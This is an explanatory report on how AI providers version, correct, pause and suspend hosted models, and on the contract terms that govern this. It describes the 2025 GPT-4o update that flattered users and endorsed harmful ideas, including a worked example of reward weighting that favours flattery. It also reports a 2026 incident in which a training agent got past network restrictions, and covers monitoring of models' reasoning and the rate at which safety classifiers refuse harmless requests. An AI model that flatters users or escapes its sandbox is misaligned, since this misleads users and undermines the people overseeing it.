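# Providers' rights to alter or suspend deployed AI models for safety reasons

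## Hosted models, their versions and the competing demands on them

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, called providers here, develop large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. A hosted model runs on computers controlled by the provider or by a cloud company working with it. Customers are the businesses that buy access, often to build their own products on the model. They send it text or images and get answers back, but never hold a copy of the model.

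Because a hosted model runs on the provider's systems, the provider can change it, restrict it or switch it off without touching the customer's computers. Contract and law determine whether it may do so for safety reasons, how much warning it must give and who bears the cost. The answers also depend on technical details, above all on what a version name fixes and what can still change under it.

### From request to answer

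The customer's software sends a request to the provider's application programming interface (API). The request names a model and contains the material to process. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, each request also carries a secret key that identifies the account, and each response carries an identifier that the customer can log and give to support staff if something goes wrong.

A system prompt is a block of instructions placed before the user's first message, and it shapes the whole exchange. Customers write their own, and providers sometimes add text that customers cannot read. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, researchers who wanted a dated version of GPT-5 did not object to this hidden text as long as it stayed fixed. They worried that the model's behaviour would change after they had published results.

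A safety classifier is a separate, smaller system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Customers can also run a checking model themselves. OpenAI's *Models* lists omni-moderation, which identifies potentially harmful text and images.

The model processes any input that passes the filters with its weights, the very many numbers fixed by training. It calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, then a sampling step picks one and adds it to the answer, and the process repeats. The finished answer may also pass through filters before it is returned. Some checks run while the model is working. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* lists monitoring for misaligned behaviour (conduct at odds with what the model's makers or users intend) that can stop a conversation for review.

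So the customer writes one set of instructions and chooses among the weights on offer. The provider controls everything else that shapes the answer.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

A snapshot is a named version of a model, often with a date in the name, whose weights the provider commits not to change. An alias is a name that points to whichever version the provider currently chooses. Version pinning means calling a snapshot by its own name, so the model does not change unless the customer acts.

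Model names can mislead. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias that the company moved to a new snapshot four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026, each time recommending other models for products in live use. An alias can also stand for a set of permissions. "Daybreak Blue", which OpenAI reserves for approved security work, points to general-purpose models with safeguards suited to defensive tasks.

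Customers who pin a model snapshot get a firm promise about its weights but a much looser one about the service, which is less than they tend to assume. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model name, but says that the systems around the weights, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change. These changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and Anthropic tells customers who notice a shift on a stable name that this is the most likely cause.

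Retirement is the planned, announced end of a version's service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages: active, legacy (no further updates), deprecated (still working, with a retirement date and a recommended replacement) and retired (requests fail). OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "deprecated" in much the same way and "shut down" for the final stage. Retirement does not destroy the model, at least at Anthropic, which has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists.

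Snapshots do not last long by the standards of business software. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name. OpenAI has scheduled the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months. One GPT-4 snapshot from June 2023 stayed on sale for more than three years. Still, a customer who builds on a new model should expect to have to move off it, even if no safety problem arises.

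### Who contracts with whom

In the simplest arrangement, the customer deals directly with the provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the customer use the model in products for its own users, and make the customer responsible for judging whether the answers suit its purpose. These terms exclude consumer use. OpenAI likewise has *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals who use ChatGPT and similar services, and separate business terms for the API.

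Behind the customer stand people who have agreed to nothing with the provider. The May 2025 version of the Services Agreement of OpenAI calls them End Users and makes the customer responsible for everything they do through its product. It also rules out third-party beneficiaries, so an End User gains no right to sue OpenAI under it. (A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.)

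Many businesses buy through a cloud company instead, and the cloud company may set its own retirement dates. Anthropic's dates apply on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Amazon sets the dates on Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon operates, and Google sets them on Google Cloud. Two customers who get Claude through Amazon can therefore lose the same model on different days, even though Anthropic describes snapshots with the same date as identical on every platform.

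Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, adds a choice of its own. For each standard deployment (one customer's configured instance of a model) the customer picks one of three policies:

- move to the new default version as soon as there is one;
- move only when the current version expires;
- never move automatically, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement.

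Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default. Under the first policy, the model behind a product can change on Microsoft's schedule without the customer doing anything at the time, and a customer who has forgotten which policy it chose may mistake the change for a fault.

The chain from provider to user is longest when an application maker builds a product on a hosted model and sells it to others. The product's users have a contract with the maker, usually have none with the provider for that use, and may not know which version of the model they depend on. In *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a user of Replit, a platform for building software, asked on its forum whether the company pinned a snapshot or called an alias, since a project might stop working when the alias did. This is a single forum question, but the difficulty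 is built into the arrangement, because providers send retirement notices to their own customers, and the notices reach users only if those customers pass them on. Make, which sells a tool for automating office tasks, did so in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, warning its users that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date.

### Why customers want a model to stay the same

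Suppose an insurer builds an assistant that reads incoming claims, extracts the date and type of loss, and marks doubtful cases for a human adjuster. Its staff write a system prompt, test it on old claims with known outcomes, and adjust the wording until the assistant marks roughly the right ones. These tests cover only one snapshot of the model. A newer snapshot might read claims better on average but miss more doubtful water-damage claims, or it might write dates in a different order, which would break the program that reads its answers.

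OpenAI tells customers to expect changes in behaviour between snapshots, and recommends that they pin a version and run their own evaluations (tests of the model on their tasks). It had already explained in 2023 that most measures improve with a new release but performance on some tasks may get worse, according to a passage that a user quotes in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

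Switching models takes work even when the new model is better. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells its own services, describes teams that spend weeks fitting prompts to one model's quirks and lose part of that effort when the model changes. Microsoft advises businesses to list each application's importance, region, model version, upgrade policy, fallback and owner before upgrading anything. Code may also need to change. From Claude 4.7 onward, Anthropic returns an error if a request sets a non-default "temperature", which controls how random the sampling is. If the insurer had lowered the temperature to get more uniform answers, its requests would fail on the replacement model until someone rewrote them.

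Regulation can further increase the work that a new version requires. If a regulator oversees decisions that rely on the assistant's output, or if the law treats the product as a medical device, the customer may have to repeat its validation and document the result before using the new version. This can take longer than the notice period the provider gives. If the provider changes the model without notice, the customer ends up running a version it has not validated.

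Perhaps the customers' best argument is that they are responsible for judging a model that the provider can change. Both Anthropic and OpenAI leave each customer to decide whether the model's answers are fit for its purpose, but a customer can only judge a model it has tested.

### Why providers want freedom to act

Testing before release does not find every defect. Some appear only when millions of people use a model in ways its testers never tried. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. A provider that had promised never to change or withdraw a released version could only wait for customers to move to another version.

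Customers of a hosted model share the same weights and much of the same infrastructure, so a fault reaches all of them at once. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and on 25 September it fixed an error in how both models encoded images. The error had degraded their understanding of pictures, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI reported no risk to safety, but a dangerous fault in the same place would have spread as widely. The fix also reached every customer without their having to install anything, which is the main practical argument for central control. With installed software, old and defective copies can stay in use for years.

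The same episode also supports the customers' case. Anyone who had tested image tasks in those three days had tested a faulty model and had to test again after the change, even though it was plainly an improvement. A correction can also be wrong, and a bad one reaches everyone as fast as a good one. If a provider tightens a safety classifier to stop requests about causing injuries, for example, the insurer may find that the assistant now refuses to read personal-injury claims.

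Providers can also see threats that individual customers cannot, such as an attack spread over many accounts that can look harmless in each. Sometimes the decision is not the provider's, as with the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, where the issue was government power. These reasons justify acting quickly when there is a danger or a legal duty, but do little to justify it when the reason is cost.

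### Three kinds of change

Much of the argument over providers' rights is confused because the same contract terms, and sometimes the same clause, cover changes with different causes.

| Kind of change | Cause | Who feels it | What the customer can do about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety correction | Dangerous behaviour in the model, whoever uses it | Every customer on the model | Little, beyond adding filters of its own |
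| Commercial retirement | Capacity, cost or falling use | Every customer still on the version | Nothing, but it can plan a move |
| Measure against misuse | The conduct of one customer or its users | That customer and everyone who relies on its product | Stop the conduct and ask for access back |

Most retirements that providers explain are for commercial reasons. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI has cited declining use, reliability and a wish to make choosing a model easier. However, both companies open their retirement pages by referring to the launch of "safer and more capable" models, and customers cannot tell from that phrase whether a hazard in the old version played any part. In some cases OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for continued access after the shutdown date, which suggests that it does not consider those models dangerous.

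The suspension clause of Anthropic's commercial terms mixes safety and commercial reasons more plainly. Anthropic may temporarily stop a customer's access because of a risk to the service or an attack on it, a breach by the customer or any of its users, a legal prohibition, a material increase in the cost of providing the service, or the loss of service from one of Anthropic's own suppliers. Whatever the reason, Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give notice and is not liable for the customer's losses, so an insurer suspended because costs rose is treated the same as one suspended after an attack. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement kept updates and suspensions in separate clauses, and a customer who received notice of an update that materially reduced the service could leave the agreement.

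Two tests help to distinguish the reasons for a change. If the provider would have made the change even to a harmless model, the reason is commercial, and the provider seldom has a good excuse for short notice. If the customer could have prevented the change by behaving differently, it is a measure against misuse and should apply only to that customer.

A single event can lead to several kinds of measure. Suppose that a user of another company's product finds a wording that gets past a model's safeguards. The provider suspends that company's account, tightens the classifier for everybody, and brings forward the retirement of an older version that it does not think worth repairing. The insurer, which did nothing wrong, is affected by the second and third measures. It sees only that some claims now come back unread and that it has a few weeks to test a replacement.

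## How a provider changes or withdraws a running model

A provider that finds a fault in a running model can edit the system prompt, tighten a safety classifier, send requests to a fallback model, limit features or accounts, roll back the weights, or withdraw the model. These measures differ in speed, how many customers they affect, and how much of the customers' work they undo. When OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it used a quick, crude measure first and a slower, more thorough one a day later.

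### From restriction to repair

An early plan for such measures came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, started from the worry that some catastrophic risks may emerge only after a model is in use. They set out a framework with four phases: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery with follow-up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later paper from the same institute, lists the corrections that a developer can carry out:

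- restrictions on particular users;
- limits on how often users can call the model;
- restrictions on capabilities or features;
- restrictions on use cases;
- shutdown of the model.

The 2024 paper treats these as points on a spectrum that developers can combine. It adds that they work only if the developer has set thresholds for using them and continuously logs and monitors the model.

All five corrections take something away from users. That suits a model that somebody could use to cause a catastrophe, where the aim is to keep a capability from people who would misuse it. It suits the GPT-4o case less well, because the model behaved badly towards ordinary people who still needed a working assistant, so OpenAI had to give them something better in its place. Prompt edits, fallback models and rollbacks all do this, and they belong in any current list of corrections.

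O'Brien and colleagues also discuss why a company might hold back, including harm to the company itself and problems of coordination. For example, a provider that withdraws a popular hosted model loses revenue at once and may permanently lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same fault.

Since then, companies have begun to build their own procedures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI has introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models. Disclosure helps outsiders learn of a fault, but customers also need to know how the correction will affect their products, which depends on the measure the provider chooses.

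### Changes that leave the weights alone

Editing the system prompt is usually the quickest measure, because the provider only has to replace a block of text. New conversations use the new wording as soon as it reaches the servers. A change to ChatGPT's instructions affects users of the edited version but not API customers, who write their own system prompts. An edit affects API customers only if the provider changes hidden text that it adds to their requests.

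Prompt edits break little, but an instruction to flatter less may make the answers curt or clash with a customer's own instruction to be warm. The larger problem is that the weights still carry the tendency the provider wants to suppress, so a long conversation or a contrary request can bring it out again. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that experts saw no easy fix for models that are too eager to please.

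Tightening a safety classifier takes a little more preparation. A typical classifier scores each request or answer for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks anything above a set threshold. The provider can lower the threshold by changing one setting, or train the classifier on new examples, which takes longer. It can also add a new classifier, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. In each case the model's weights stay the same, so the change can reach customers who have pinned a snapshot.

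A tighter classifier refuses some harmless requests, especially on subjects that resemble the dangerous ones, so it affects some customers more than others. A classifier for violence will refuse some requests from insurers and crime novelists, and one for cyberattacks will refuse some from people who defend networks. Refusals also disrupt software more than people. A person can rephrase the question, but an insurer's program that expects a date and a type of loss may stop when it receives an apology instead.

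A provider can avoid a complete stop by sending the blocked request, or in an emergency every request, to a fallback model that it considers safer. The customer gets an answer, but from a model that it may never have tested, and the answer can be worse or in a different format. The request can also fail outright, as the insurer's requests would if they moved to a Claude model that rejects their temperature setting.

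Silent fallback also makes quality harder to measure. Suppose 3% of the insurer's claims go to a second model that misses twice as many doubtful cases. The overall error rate rises too little for anyone to notice, but the claims that triggered the classifier, which probably include the most sensitive ones, are handled less accurately. The insurer can detect this only if it records which model wrote each answer.

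### Limits on features and accounts

Providers can also remove one function and leave the rest of the model running. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API. The update also ended support for canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, in that model and in GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI presented this as a product change and let paying users keep canvas for a limited time through older models. A provider could not offer such a grace period for a dangerous feature, because users could still reach the feature through the older models.

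If a provider discovers that a model misuses its ability to run code, the provider could switch off code execution within minutes and leave text generation unchanged. The insurer's assistant, which only reads documents and fills in fields, would be unaffected. A product that books travel or repairs software by running code would stop working entirely, even though the provider had described the change as a restriction on one feature.

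Limits on request rates hurt a different group: customers whose legitimate demand comes in bursts. The limits slow down anyone trying to extract dangerous material in bulk, and most customers never reach them. But an insurer that normally sends a few hundred claims a day may send several thousand after a storm and hit the limit when its policyholders most need an answer.

Account limits are narrower still. According to OpenAI's list of API changes, the company's Daybreak Red programme gives access to models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, trained for work like penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Customers need separate approval, which the provider can revoke for one account without affecting others. This makes account limits the most precise measure available, provided that the provider's records are right.

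At least one withdrawal of access in 2026 was apparently a mistake. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that five researchers told the news site TechCrunch they had lost access to Trusted Access for Cyber, another OpenAI programme for approved users. OpenAI attributed the loss to a technical error on its side and asked the researchers to verify their identity again. SentiSense's account is second-hand, but the mistake is an ordinary one, and an affected customer cannot tell it from a deliberate sanction.

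### Rollback and withdrawal

A rollback changes the model's weights, so it can remove a fault that came from training. The provider must have kept the earlier version and have enough machines ready to run it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

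An unrelated OpenAI outage shows why a provider might not want to rush a model change. OpenAI's models share a pool of computing capacity, and automated systems move that capacity between them. According to an incident report on the company's status page, a safety mechanism paused some of these moves while the systems kept queuing new ones based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the queued moves ran at once and took several of the engines that run the models out of service. For about 30 minutes, customers saw errors on models including GPT-4.1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. A provider that switched hundreds of millions of users to an older model in one step would risk the same kind of failure on a larger scale.

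Rolling back also discards whatever was good in the new version. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and the rollback removed these along with the fault. Users had been adapting to the update for only a few days, so the loss was small. After six months, customers would have rewritten their prompts for it, and a rollback would feel like another forced migration. By then, a provider will usually do better to release a corrected version and move everyone to it.

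Withdrawal is the bluntest measure because it affects every customer at once. Requests for the model fail or go to a replacement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT. Thousands of users complained, and within about a week OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for everyone on a paid plan (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Business customers were better protected. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT Enterprise subscribers could still use all of the models for the time being, and OpenAI told the site that it had no current plan to retire the older models in the API.

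That was a commercial withdrawal, and a safety withdrawal might follow a different pattern. If the danger is something the model can do, such as help build a weapon, it exists in the API as much as in ChatGPT, so leaving business customers on the old model would make little sense. But a provider worried about how the model treats people who confide in it could reasonably remove it from the consumer product first and leave it running for customers who use it to sort invoices.

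Withdrawing a model is least disruptive before anyone depends on it. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). No customer had built anything on it, so no product failed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy means that a model seeks the user's approval at the expense of a useful or truthful answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model tailoring its responses to look better to the people who judge them without improving them. Mild sycophancy, such as calling an ordinary question brilliant, is common, but the worse forms matter for safety. VentureBeat (2025) wrote that users had seen the updated GPT-4o support delusions and destructive ideas. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a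 newsletter article that cites Bloomberg, one user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger, and got them.

OpenAI began rolling the update out on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It monitored early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Some users therefore had the faulty model for almost five days, part of that time with the corrective prompt. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's account, the programmer Willison (2025) interpreted the prompt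 change as a temporary fix while the rollback went ahead.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them using several reward signals and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI has to choose how much each signal counts.

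The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the combined changes in the update weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a user proposes a bad business idea, and that training scores each answer for accuracy and for its chance of a thumbs-up. A frank answer gets 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If only accuracy counts, the frank answer wins. If approval receives 40% of the weight, the totals are

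- frank answer: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68;
- flattering answer: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Training now pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody told it to flatter and the accuracy signal has not changed at all.

OpenAI gave two different explanations within a few days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as something OpenAI already used to shape its models. The fuller account of 2 May described the signal as an addition, one of several changes that had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model more sycophantic. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have trained on the buttons in this way before. OpenAI called its second explanation an early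 assessment, so it is best to treat the exact mixture of causes as unsettled.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions before release, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch concentrated on harm by malicious users, whereas this version put the users themselves at risk. In A/B tests, which compared the new version with the old one, the small number of users given the new version appeared to like it.

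The A/B result was less reassuring than it looked, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that has learned to earn approval will naturally do well on such a test, so the test was very unlikely to expose the fault.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they talked mainly about tone and style and did not flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to this vague unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The company promised to add sycophancy to its release tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when they are hard to measure, and to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT.

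OpenAI's choice was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. Testers of any product will complain that a new version feels different, and a company that held back a release for every such complaint would release very little.

### Whether business customers got the update

Most API customers were almost certainly unaffected. In both of its accounts, OpenAI refers to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. On the day of the release, Neowin (2025), a technology news site, reported that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet through the API. Customers who called a dated snapshot of GPT-4o had fixed weights, so neither the update nor the rollback changed the model their products used.

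It is unclear whether the update and its rollback also reached API customers who used the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest". In March, Willison (2025) described the alias as giving API users the same model that ChatGPT used. The Decoder, reporting on the rollback, wrote that it still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. If the alias followed ChatGPT automatically, these customers received the sycophantic version and then lost it without doing anything themselves.

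The update probably did not reach the API alias. In March, OpenAI announced separately on its developer account that it had updated the alias, which suggests that the alias did not change automatically with ChatGPT. Neowin's report from release day is consistent with this. But OpenAI did not mention the alias in either of its statements about the episode, so a customer who saw strange behaviour on it between 25 and 29 April 2025 cannot rule out the update as the cause.

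Businesses whose staff used ChatGPT directly were in a weaker position because they had no snapshot to call. OpenAI's accounts of the incident do not distinguish between private and business users of ChatGPT. A company whose employees drafted staff appraisals in ChatGPT that weekend may have got unusually positive ones.

The same gap between products still exists, because OpenAI updates its current API alias, "chat-latest", separately from ChatGPT. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI moved the alias to the model that serves ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, whereas in August it had described the alias as following only Plus and Pro. A customer who calls the alias today chooses to use the same model as ChatGPT's paying users, including any faulty update that OpenAI carries over.

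### What safety measures cost

In 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of powerful models, adding a second system that reads a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of trouble. The monitoring covers all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools, and all use of GPT-6 Astra to produce answers, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use to produce answers.

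An OpenAI spokesperson said that the figure reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it, so it is little guide to a business customer's bill. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot use the 20% to calculate the company's overall cost. They also have no easy way to check the figure, which is OpenAI's estimate of its own system.

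Computing power is also the burden that customers notice least. They care more about harmless requests that the system now refuses, and a small change in a classifier can cause many such refusals. A hypothetical provider might handle 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous.

| | Old threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 800 (80%) | 950 (95%) |
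| Harmless requests refused | about 10,000 (0.1%) | about 50,000 (0.5%) |

The tighter setting stops 150 more dangerous requests but refuses about 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 270 for each extra dangerous request stopped. That trade would be well worth making to prevent help with a biological weapon, but absurd to prevent rude jokes. With figures like these, a provider can truthfully say that its classifier is wrong only half a percent of the time while thousands of users complain.

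The average also doesn't show who is most affected by wrongful refusals. If the insurer sends 2,000 claims a day and wrongful refusals are spread evenly, about ten of its claims would be refused. But if the classifier reacts to descriptions of injuries, it might refuse 40 of the insurer's 200 injury claims and none of the rest.

A customer can measure the effect of a change itself if it has already saved a fixed set of old, harmless requests and the model's answers to them, since it cannot query the old system after an unannounced change. After a change, it runs the requests again, counts new refusals and compares the answers. If 2,000 requests produce no refusals, the customer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.15% for requests like those in the set (a standard rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of requests). With 50 requests and no refusals, the same rule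 gives an upper limit of 6%.

Lost accuracy is harder to measure, and user satisfaction is a poor guide to it. In OpenAI's A/B tests, people seemed to like a model that was worse for them. A correction that removes flattery may therefore lower ratings even when the answers have become more accurate. A customer that judges a safety change by its own users' ratings could repeat OpenAI's April 2025 mistake of relying on user approval, and object to the fix. The insurer can judge accuracy better by comparing the extracted dates and types of loss with what its adjusters later found to be true.

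### The pause of September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause that sounded as if it might affect every customer with an agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. On 20 September an agent in a training run had got past the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", as quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Inference is the ordinary running of a model to produce answers, which is what customers pay for. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it.

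The evidence strongly suggests that this applied only to OpenAI's internal use of its models, although read literally it would have switched off browsing, code execution and every other tool for customers of the company's best models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October, so internal inference is presumably what it had paused. The spokesperson's remark about monitoring costs similarly referred to inference in general but turned out to mean OpenAI's own research. On 23 October, OpenAI wrote in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its research settings "differ from those in which customers use our released models".

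The incident also suggests that OpenAI did not pause customers' tools. The agent escaped through a hole in the network around a training environment, where customers' requests do not run. Pausing customers' tools would have cost OpenAI a good deal without fixing the security hole. None of the reports mentions a customer who lost access to tools. OpenAI also kept maintaining its released models, and on 25 September, the day it announced the pause, it fixed the image fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

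The pause very probably did not reach paying customers, though OpenAI could have told them so with one sentence in its first statement. A business that ran agents on GPT-6 Astra and read the announcement on a Friday evening had good reason to wonder whether its product would work on Monday. According to the Los Angeles Times, this was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. The next fault may be in a model that customers already use, and a pause on tool use would then stop their agents within hours.

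## Emergency suspension clauses

A provider can always stop a model that runs on its own computers, but whether it can do so without breaching its contracts depends largely on the suspension clause, which allows a temporary stop without ending the agreement. Providers seem to have drafted these clauses mainly for outside attacks and customers who misuse the service. The clauses fit less well when the customer has done nothing wrong and the danger comes from the model.

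### Six parts to look for

Suspension clauses vary in wording, but most deal with the same six matters:

- the trigger, meaning the events that allow a suspension;
- the standard of belief, or how sure the provider must be that such an event has occurred;
- the scope, which may be one function or a whole account;
- notice, before or after the event;
- restoration, meaning when and on what condition access returns;
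- liability, or what the provider owes if the suspension causes a loss.

The other parts of a suspension clause, such as the scope and length of the suspension, matter as much as the trigger. A broad trigger may do an insurer little harm if the provider has to limit the suspension to the feature that caused the problem. If the provider can close the whole account for as long as it likes, the insurer has little protection even when the trigger is narrow.

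### OpenAI's agreement of May 2025

OpenAI's Services Agreement replaced its older business terms on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on the company's forum. Section 8 of the May 2025 text gives OpenAI one power over individual users and another over the customer's whole access.

OpenAI's milder power applies to individual users. If an End User breaks the agreement or causes a "Security Emergency", OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and may do so itself if the customer does not act promptly. This is more useful for companies whose staff have their own ChatGPT accounts than for customers who have built a product on the API, because the product's users normally log in with the customer and have no OpenAI account to suspend. If one policyholder sends abusive material through an insurer's claims assistant, OpenAI must either rely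 on the insurer to block that person or limit the insurer's own access.

OpenAI may limit or suspend the customer's access if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if it is "necessary to prevent or terminate a Security Emergency". A separate clause covers unpaid bills. "Limit" includes milder measures, such as lower request rates or the loss of one feature.

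The agreement defines a Security Emergency as a use of the service "by Customer or a Customer End User" that could reasonably lead to a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement of other people's rights, or liability for OpenAI or a third party. The name is misleading because the danger need not be urgent or concern security. For example, a customer could cause a Security Emergency if its product generates images that might infringe a copyright.

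Suspension must be "necessary" to prevent a use that could reasonably lead to harm, so OpenAI doesn't have to wait for harm to happen. The clause does not make OpenAI's own opinion decisive. OpenAI may also suspend for any breach, however small, without showing that suspension was necessary. Its older *Business Terms* allowed suspension for policy violations only if they were "repeated or material", so the 2025 text is harsher to customers on this point.

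OpenAI must use reasonable efforts to notify the customer before it acts, but may skip advance notice "to the extent reasonably necessary". In a Security Emergency, it must also use reasonable efforts to tailor the suspension narrowly. For instance, if the insurer's problem comes from one function that runs code, OpenAI should try to disable only that function and keep claims processing running. Once it verifies that the customer has resolved the problem, it must use reasonable efforts to help restore access promptly.

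Section 8 does not address liability, so the agreement's general limits apply. They exclude lost profits and other indirect losses in most cases and generally cap the rest at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Neither limit applies to a party that was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. A suspended customer may still owe a minimum spending commitment, which is non-cancellable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, because section 8 does not cancel it. When it suspends a customer, OpenAI may also share information about abusive content as the law requires or as is reasonably necessary to protect others.

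### Whether a faulty model counts as a Security Emergency

Suppose OpenAI finds that a released model encourages self-harm in long, emotional conversations. Two customers use the model without breaking any rules, one to run a companionship app and the other, an insurer, to read claims.

A provider's lawyer would argue that every harm from a hosted model results from someone's use of it. The app's users talk to the model, and that use could reasonably result in a credible risk of harm. The definition does not require the customer to have meant harm or even to have been careless. On this reading, OpenAI can suspend the app's access to the model.

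The rest of section 8 makes this reading less natural. Access returns once the *customer* has resolved the condition that led to the suspension, but an app maker cannot repair OpenAI's weights. The power over individual users also makes sense only if a particular user has caused the trouble. These terms seem written for a customer that has done something wrong, or at least has something to fix.

For the companionship app, the provider's reading is probably still the better one, because the definition covers the case even though the restoration term fits it badly. That reading fails for the insurer, because the definition concerns the use made by that customer and its own users, and extracting a date from a claim form could not reasonably result in self-harm. The insurer's use is therefore not a Security Emergency, whatever the model does elsewhere, and OpenAI would need another basis for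 taking the model away from the insurer.

The same limit matters when the danger arises outside any customer's product. If an agent escapes during training, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026, or if a thief copies a model's weights, no customer's use has caused the problem. A stolen API key is different, because the agreement counts anyone who accesses the service under the customer's account as an End User. A thief who uses the insurer's key is probably an End User, which would make the insurer the source of the emergency under section 8 even though it was the victim of the theft.

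OpenAI's older terms let it suspend access "to prevent a security risk or other credible risk of harm" to itself, the service or any third party, even if the risk did not come from the customer's use. These terms are undated, but several of their clauses match OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). The newer clause links the risk to the customer's use. OpenAI may have added this link to reassure business customers, or because its drafters were thinking only of misuse. Either way, a customer in a dispute could cite the change as a sign that the newer clause does not cover a faulty model.

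A customer could also argue that OpenAI reserves broad discretion explicitly when it wants it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which prevail over the main agreement if the two conflict, allow it to remove GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share, at any time, for any reason and without notice. The Service terms contain nothing similar for the underlying models. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the main agreement's clause on updates may have the same effect.

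### The versions of 2026

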